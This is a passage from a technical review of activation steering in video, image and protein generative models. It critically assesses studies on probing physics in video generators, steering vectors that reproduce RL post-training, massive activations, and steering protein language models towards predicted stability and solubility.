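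These results don't rule out late steering of image tokens. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) concentrates its learned changes on late denoising steps and has a strength setting that controls the tradeoff between content and style. Late steps may suit changing an image's appearance while keeping its layout.

### Reading and steering movement in video

Video generators resemble traffic forecasters more than image generators do, because each of their tokens covers a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators represent physical quantities and whether those representations can be used to control movement. It used versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 that continue a given first frame.

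The researchers rendered videos of rolling, colliding and falling balls in a physics simulator, which supplied the exact speed, direction and gravity. They added noise to each video, ran it through the model, and trained linear probes to predict these quantities from the hidden states. The probes predicted many of them accurately, and worked best on the 1% to 2% of tokens around the ball.

Gravity cannot be seen in a single frame. A probe explained only 7% to 12% of the variation in gravity from one frame of the clean latent, but 41% to 81% from the transformer's hidden states for the same frame. The network must therefore have combined information from several frames and stored the result near the ball.

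Steering worked only for whether the ball moved left or right. Kneifl and colleagues took videos in which the ball would normally roll left and, while the video was still mostly noise, moved the hidden states towards the probe's direction for "right". In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than a prompt asking for rightward movement. The prompt succeeded in 30% of videos with Wan, 4% with Open-Sora and 1.7% with CogVideoX. Pushing towards "left" never reversed the ball, as expected.

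As in SHIFT, every token had its own vector. These vectors might represent "move right", or they might store the places where a ball rolling right appears in later frames. The robot policy π0.5 had a similar ambiguity between an object and its location. Using the same vectors with the ball starting somewhere else would help distinguish the two possibilities. Steering failed when Kneifl and colleagues added the same vector to every token.

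They also couldn't steer speed, although probes predicted it accurately. The accurate probes averaged over many tokens, and probes with separate weights for each token needed more than the 200 videos available per scenario. RedMotion is easier to steer in this respect because it has a hidden state for each road user. In a video, a ball moves from token to token, so a speed vector might have to follow it. None of these experiments tried to steer the camera.

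### Optimal control with text prompts

*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies to video a kind of planning also used in robot models. This is difficult because a video model's hidden states are so large. For a 41-frame clip, one layer of Wan2.1-14B has about 88 million numbers in its hidden states, so a matrix describing how each of them affects each number in the next layer would take up more than 30 petabytes.

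As in the robot models, the method compresses the hidden states, typically to 64 numbers, and applies a push proportional to the shortfall from a target strength. It applies this push to the text embeddings that the video tokens attend to. Hong and colleagues compute the matrix that converts the shortfall into a push in advance and reuse it for new prompts.

One demonstration used 20 prompt pairs, made by adding "red" to some of the nouns. A cyberpunk scene became steadily redder as the weight on reaching the target increased. The control is easy to interpret, although the evidence is a row of pictures rather than a measured calibration curve.

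On prompts designed to produce harmful videos, steering reduced the average share of violations in Wan from 36.9% to about 14%, while the best competing method reached 26.1%. Steering also changed the videos' content more than competing methods did. It scored 0.61 on a measure of similarity to the unsteered version, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for the others.

Removing harmful content has to change the video somewhat, so a lower similarity isn't necessarily a fault. But a method can also reduce violations by steering more strongly. The comparison would be fairer if every method had the same similarity score. It also lacks a baseline that adds a constant vector to the same text tokens at every layer and step, which would show how much the optimal control contributes.

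### Vectors that copy reinforcement learning

A vector named "red", "Snoopy" or "rolling right" should have the effect its name describes, and an experiment can refute this. Training can also produce vectors that improve a score without making it clear which property each one changes.

Developers often finish training an image generator with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts its weights to earn a higher reward, for example for legible text or images that people prefer. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues test how much of the improvement from RL a fixed set of vectors can reproduce. They freeze the pre-RL model and apply the usual rule, h ← h + αs, to every token after every block. The vector s is the same for all prompts and all tokens in a stream, but it differs between blocks, text and image streams, runs with and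 without the prompt, and the early and late halves of denoising.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 47 block outputs with 1,536 numbers per token. With two runs and two halves, this makes 188 vectors and

47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768

trainable numbers. The RL update they imitate has 18.8 million.

To train the vectors, the researchers generate images with the RL-tuned model, add noise to them again, and give the noisy versions to both models. They then adjust s to minimise the average squared difference between the velocities:

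L = E‖v_steered − v_RL‖²

This loss does not use the reward. For comparison, a second set of vectors was computed as the difference of means between the two models' hidden states. The table shows the share of the RL gain that each set of vectors recovered.

| Model | What RL rewarded | Difference of means | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
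| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Flux.1[dev] | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B variant (video) | Solving visual tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

Across six image models, the trained vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3%. For legible text, the part of the trained vectors at right angles to the difference of means retained 96% of their gain, so the difference of means captures very little of what makes them useful. Random vectors of the same length made images much worse, so the direction matters.

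### A vector and a rank-1 weight update

A layer with weight matrix W turns an input z into Wz. The smallest kind of LoRA, a rank-1 update, changes the weights by baᵀ, so the output becomes

(W + baᵀ)z = Wz + (a·z)·b

This also adds a multiple of a fixed direction b, but the multiple, a·z, depends on the input. If a·z is 2 for one token and −1 for another, the first receives 2b and the second −b. A steering vector adds the same amount to both, as a new bias term in the layer would.

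To test whether variable strength helps, the researchers trained a LoRA with as many parameters as the steering vectors. Both recovered 90.8% of the gain in human preference on Stable Diffusion. For legible text, the LoRA recovered 97.0% of the gain and the vectors 94.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Truncating the original RL update to rank 1 kept only 43% of the preference gain and 63% of the text gain, but this comparison is weaker because the researchers did not retrain the truncated update.

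A constant push can still affect every prompt differently because attention responds to it differently. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text. If steering shifts all text keys by the same δ, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ/√d)

where q is the image token's query and d is its length. Starting from a share of 20%, one image token might double its odds and give the text 33%, while another might halve them and give it 11%. When the researchers restored the original text keys and values that image tokens read, only 20.5% of the gain in legible text remained.

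The title's claim that RL post-training "is" activation steering goes further than this evidence. Adding a constant vector is enough to get most of the reward, but the RL update changes different tokens differently. Averaging those changes over tokens and prompts closed only 31% of the squared velocity gap for legible text. Meral and colleagues also used RL to train constant vectors directly, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and this slightly exceeded the gains of ordinary RL for both legible text and human preference.

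The vectors are also hard to interpret. Two training runs for legible text reached nearly the same score with vectors whose cosine similarity was only 0.33, so neither set can be the unique direction for legible text. The human-preference vectors also reproduce RL's side effects, reducing colour variation to 54% of its original level and variety among images for one prompt to 52%.

### Steering massive activations

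*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changes a single coordinate that has no named meaning. Massive activations are hidden-state values far larger than the rest. In Wan2.1-1.3B, they occur in coordinate 1,188, where the peak is 59 times the average magnitude. They are strongest in the first frame and at the edges of later frames, where the compressed video contains less information.

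Massive activations seem to control the size of the other values in their token. Before attention and the feed-forward network, the model rescales each hidden state to a standard size. In a state such as (50, 1, 1), the large number determines almost the whole length, so doubling it roughly halves the other two after rescaling. When Cheng and colleagues raised the massive activations at the selected tokens to 2.5 times the largest one present, the next block's updates to those tokens fell by about half. Setting the activations to zero made the updates 1.3 to 1.5 times as large.

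Their method replaces the value at first-frame and edge tokens during early denoising:

h ← α · max|h| · sign(h)

The maximum is over all video tokens at that layer and step. The method overwrites the coordinate, whereas a control vector adds to it.

The method raised Wan2.1's total score on VBench, a test of video quality and agreement with the prompt, from 81.39 to 81.76. Three other models gained 0.11 to 0.27 points. Viewers preferred the steered videos in 55% to 58% of comparisons, but only nine people took part, so these small margins could be partly chance. Changing an ordinary coordinate had no benefit, which supports the focus on massive activations. The choice of tokens is less well supported, because steering the interior of later frames instead of their edges worked nearly as well.

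This coordinate steadies the video as a whole and can't be used to adjust individual features, such as the speed of a car or the color of the sky. When Cheng and colleagues combined it with two other quality-improving methods, the share of videos with substantial movement fell by less than one percentage point in each case.

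## Protein sequence models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common amino acids, so biologists can write the chain as a string of letters. A protein language model is a transformer that learns from millions of these strings, with each amino acid as a token. Some of these models predict the next amino acid, as a chatbot predicts the next word. Others learn to fill in gaps, as Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) explain in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*. Training hides a random set M of positions in a sequence x and minimises

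−Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible amino acids), summed over the positions i in M

Protein sequence models use the same architecture and training objectives as text models. They differ mainly in their data, which contains no words and which no human wrote. This makes them a good test of whether steering depends on human language.

### Steering towards stability and solubility

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Protein Language Models*, steered two gap-filling models, ESM-2 and ESM3, and one next-token model, ProLLaMA. ProLLaMA accepts a written description of a protein family, so ESM-2 is the cleaner test of steering a non-language model. They aimed to generate more thermostable or more soluble proteins resembling lysozyme, an enzyme that attacks bacteria. Thermostability here means the melting temperature, at which the protein unfolds.

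Few proteins have a measured melting temperature, so the researchers trained predictors and applied them to natural lysozyme-like proteins. The contrast set for stability had 100 proteins with predictions above 70 °C and 100 below 50 °C. For solubility, the cutoffs were predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.15. The control vector at each layer is the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole protein in the gap-filling models, where every position receives information from both directions, and used the last token in ProLLaMA.

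At run time, every layer after the input and every position receives

h ← ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

The division restores the hidden state's original length, so steering changes only its direction. ProLLaMA then generates a protein from left to right. ESM-2 and ESM3 start from a natural protein, replace a random tenth of its amino acids, then repeat this with the remaining positions.

The table gives predicted averages over 1,000 proteins per method, at α = 1.

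| Model | Property | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Melting temperature (°C) | 56.5 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| ESM3 | Melting temperature (°C) | 55.2 | 62.8 | 82.1 |
| ProLLaMA | Melting temperature (°C) | 56.2 | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| ESM-2 | Solubility | 0.289 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
| ESM3 | Solubility | 0.257 | 0.318 | 0.582 |
| ProLLaMA | Solubility | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.276 |

Steering outperforms fine-tuning in every row, but the fine-tuning was light. It used only the 100 desirable proteins and, in ESM-2 and ESM3, changed only the last layer. Huang and colleagues also combined the stability vector at half strength with the full solubility vector. In ESM-2 this raised both properties, but melting temperature rose less than half as much as with the stability vector alone.

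Huang and colleagues also measured diversity, which is how much each generated protein differs from its closest match among the others, and novelty, which is its average difference from natural lysozyme-like proteins. When they steered ESM-2 towards solubility, diversity rose from 0.963 to 0.998 and novelty from 0.596 to 0.880. They count this as a success, but neither number measures plausibility. Sequences that the alignment program can't match count as completely different, so random strings of amino acids would score close to 1 on both measures. The paper reports no check of whether the steered proteins would fold.

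### Choosing which positions to change

Protein engineers more often want to improve an existing protein than to write a new one. For this, Huang and colleagues use the vector twice. They first compute a score for each position k, the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the vector:

sₖ = (v·hₖ) / (‖v‖‖hₖ‖)

The method computes a score for each position at the layer where a linear classifier best separates the two halves of the contrast set. The positions with the lowest scores point most strongly away from the desired property. The method masks a few of them, fills them in with the steered model, and repeats.

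The researchers allowed eight rounds of four changes each for stability, and four rounds of two changes each for solubility and for the brightness of green fluorescent protein (GFP). They used three search methods for comparison. The next table covers the harder set of starting proteins for each property.

| Property | Before | Best search method | ESM-2, steered | ESM3, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
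| Melting temperature (°C) | 46.4 | 55.2 | 74.7 | 86.4 |
| Solubility | 0.085 | 0.530 | 0.349 | 0.397 |
| GFP brightness (log scale) | 1.33 | 1.51 | 3.91 | 3.69 |

One search method beat steering on solubility. The search methods were also at a disadvantage, because each had only the 200 proteins in the contrast set to train the predictor that guides it. Two of them normally receive new laboratory measurements after every round.

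The increase in brightness is large, but steering may not be the cause. The starting sequences are dim variants of GFP, and a protein model tends to fill gaps with the amino acids found in nature, so it could repair many of these sequences without a steering vector. Consistent with this explanation, the steered proteins differed from known bright ones by only about 1%. Filling the same positions without steering would show whether the vector caused the increase.

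### When another model does the scoring

All of these gains are predictions. The stability predictor labelled the contrast set, so the vector points towards whatever that predictor scores highly, and the same predictor then scored the results. It is also built on ESM-2, the model being steered. The test isn't completely circular, because the predictor's input is the finished amino acid sequence rather than the steered hidden states. But the test can't distinguish a stable protein from a sequence that the predictor wrongly scores as stable.

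The predictors make mistakes even on natural proteins. The solubility predictor was right 70.8% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%. Steered proteins resemble the predictors' training data less than natural proteins do, and a method that pushes towards high scores will tend to produce proteins that the predictors score too highly.

*Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under strong steering towards solubility, ESM-2 generated a protein made entirely of glycine, the simplest amino acid. The solubility predictor gave it a 0.99 probability of being soluble, but ESMFold, which predicts how proteins fold, had a confidence of only 0.35 in its structure.

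The rescaling formula helps explain how this can happen. Suppose two positions have the hidden states (3, 4) and (0, 5), both of length 5, and steering adds (500, 0) to each. After rescaling, they are about (5.00, 0.04) and (5.00, 0.05). When steering is that strong, every position has nearly the same hidden state, so the model gives the same prediction everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the lysozyme experiment with ESM-2 at several steering strengths. They trained their own predictors using the same method because the original ones weren't public. Folding confidence is ESMFold's average confidence score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

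| Steering strength | Solubility | Folding confidence | Melting temperature (°C) | Folding confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.609 | 51.8 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.351 | 60.3 | 0.452 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 46.0 | 0.461 |
| 2 | 0.672 | 0.494 | 44.9 | 0.473 |

At α = 1, the setting that Huang and colleagues recommend, the predicted melting temperature falls by 6 °C, whereas they reported a rise of 26 °C for the same model, protein family and strength. The new predictor is somewhat weaker, and the starting proteins and sampling settings differ, so the choice of predictor may not explain the whole gap. Still, a result that can change sign when the predictor is retrained is a poor basis for claiming that a protein is more stable.

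Steering also starts to lower folding confidence before it improves predicted solubility much. On a set of poorly soluble proteins, α = 0.2 raised predicted solubility only slightly, from 0.124 to 0.145, but lowered folding confidence from 0.66 to 0.60.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the hidden states at the middle layer. They subtracted the natural average from each of a state's 1,280 numbers, divided by the natural standard deviation, and added up the squares. Averaged over a protein, this sum should be roughly 1,280 for natural sequences. Steering lowered it from 1,226 to 642, close to the 604 they measured for random amino acids, though one might have expected it to rise. The steered states were closer to the natural average than natural states typically are.

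Discarding any protein whose sum is below 1,229 therefore gives a filter that takes little compute. At α = 0.5, on a varied sample of proteins, the filter kept 16% of those steered towards solubility and raised their average folding confidence from 0.401 to 0.647. Filtering unsteered proteins worked better. Those that passed had a folding confidence of 0.723 and a predicted solubility of 0.611, against a solubility of 0.491 for the steered proteins that passed. Among filtered proteins, steering did raise melting temperature, from 52.1 °C to 63.6 °C, but it lowered folding confidence. The filter doesn't target failures like the all-glycine protein, and folding confidence is itself the output of a learned model from the ESM-2 family.

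Limiting how much the vector can change the activations at each layer can avoid much of the damage. When Zhang and colleagues did this, predicted melting temperature rose from 55.3 to 64.1 °C with no loss of folding confidence. They found no equally safe setting that changed solubility as much.

In *Optimizing protein design through uncertainty-weighted steering of protein language models*, Qayyum, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allow at most eight changes per protein, because allowing more can raise predictor scores while producing repetitive, implausible sequences. They also give less weight to contrast proteins whose predicted labels are uncertain. Their best version beat the original method on solubility with a p-value of 0.0435, but this is weak evidence, since they tried 12 versions, and the score came from the solubility predictor of Huang and colleagues.

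### Properties that need no predictor

Some protein properties can be calculated directly from the sequence. Hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, can be averaged over the amino acids using a published table, and net charge can be found by counting the charged ones. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) steers a small version of ESM-2 on such properties. The results can therefore be checked without a learned predictor, which might give a steered sequence a high score even if it lacked the property.

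One study steered some proteins toward higher hydrophobicity and others toward lower, then measured the gap between the two effects. When the steering vector was 13% as long as a typical hidden state, the gap was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. At 64%, it was 1.40, about three times the natural standard deviation. This is the clearest evidence that control vectors work without human language, because the model learned only from amino acids and the change in hydrophobicity can be calculated directly from the sequences.

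To correct the steered states, Hinjos and Urcelay then trained a diffusion model on ESM-2's hidden states. After each push, they added some noise to the steered state and used the diffusion model to restore it to a typical one. At the 13% push, this increased the gap from 0.11 to 0.97. The correction made proteins more hydrophobic even without steering, but comparing the upward and downward effects largely removes this bias.

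The proteins did not stay foldable under this procedure. The starting sets had average folding scores from 0.37 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, and afterward all of them were between 0.23 and 0.32, even with no vector. The procedure replaces a random tenth of the amino acids 30 times, so about 96% of positions are replaced at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). Folding scores held up only when less than about 15% of the protein was rewritten. Some of the harm attributed to steering may therefore come from rewriting too much of the protein. This favours the method that changes a few chosen positions, although the 15% limit comes from a very small model.

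Hydrophobicity is also easy to raise by hand, by swapping in hydrophobic amino acids. As with trends in forecasts, steering would have to work better than this simple edit to be useful, and the loss of foldability makes that doubtful.

### Sparse features

Biologists have annotated many proteins position by position, so researchers can use existing databases to check what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature responds to. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) expanded the 320-dimensional hidden state of a small ESM-2 model into about 10,000 features and found many more features than neurons that match biological concepts. Changing a feature at some positions also altered the model's predictions at others. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez et al., 2025) labels every neuron automatically, without an SAE, and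 uses the labels to steer properties such as molecular weight.

Steering with these features is much less reliable than using them to detect structures. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini tried to produce zinc fingers, small folds that hold a zinc atom. Raising the two features that best covered known zinc fingers gave 24 matches in 180 sequences. Raising only one of them gave 3 matches, and raising random features gave none. Hinjos and Urcelay set a single feature to a fixed value for each of four structures and succeeded consistently only with helices. The zinc-finger feature was their best detector, but it never produced a zinc finger. They suggest that a helix depends on amino acids close together in the chain, while the other structures need distant parts of the chain to fit together.

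Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, likewise found that steering a feature that correlates with a concept doesn't always control that concept. An SAE that arranges its features in a hierarchy identified steerable features more reliably, but they were harder to interpret. In language models and driving planners too, a feature that is easy to interpret may not be useful for steering.

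Steering has had small effects on predicted enzyme activity. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* (Boxò et al., 2025) tested 45 interventions on a model that generates enzymes. Eleven changed predicted activity significantly, and only four raised the median. All four set a helpful feature to its highest observed value. None of the 13 difference-of-means vectors produced a significant increase. A 2026 review, *Steering generative models for protein design*, describes this work as steering towards "more active" enzymes but doesn't mention that the activity was predicted.

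### Laboratory evidence

There seems to be no published laboratory test of a protein made by activation steering. Zhang and colleagues state that they provide none, and Boxò and colleagues leave it to future work. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, note that the performance of other ways of guiding protein generators in real laboratory projects is unclear, because most earlier studies optimised predicted scores or used large amounts of labelled data.

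*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) comes closest to confirmation. Tsui and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE features of 24 measured variants of a protein, then raised the features with the largest probe weights. For one antibody-binding protein, they could look up how well each design binds, because an earlier laboratory study had measured 149,360 of the 160,000 possible amino acid combinations at four positions.

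| Method (50 designs each) | Average measured binding | Best |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 3.61 |
| Search guided by a probe on ESM-2's hidden states | 0.08 | 1.69 |

SAE steering had the highest average, but its lead over random mutations was only about two standard errors, and the best random design was nearly as good as the best steered one. The guided search did worse than random mutations, although its probe had the same amount of data. Tsui and colleagues again relied on a predictor for their other five datasets.

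Four positions are also too few to expose the failure that Zhang and colleagues found, because the rest of the protein stays natural. A direct test would make a steered and an unsteered version of each of a few dozen natural proteins, with the same number of changes in both, and measure how many dissolve, fold and survive heating.
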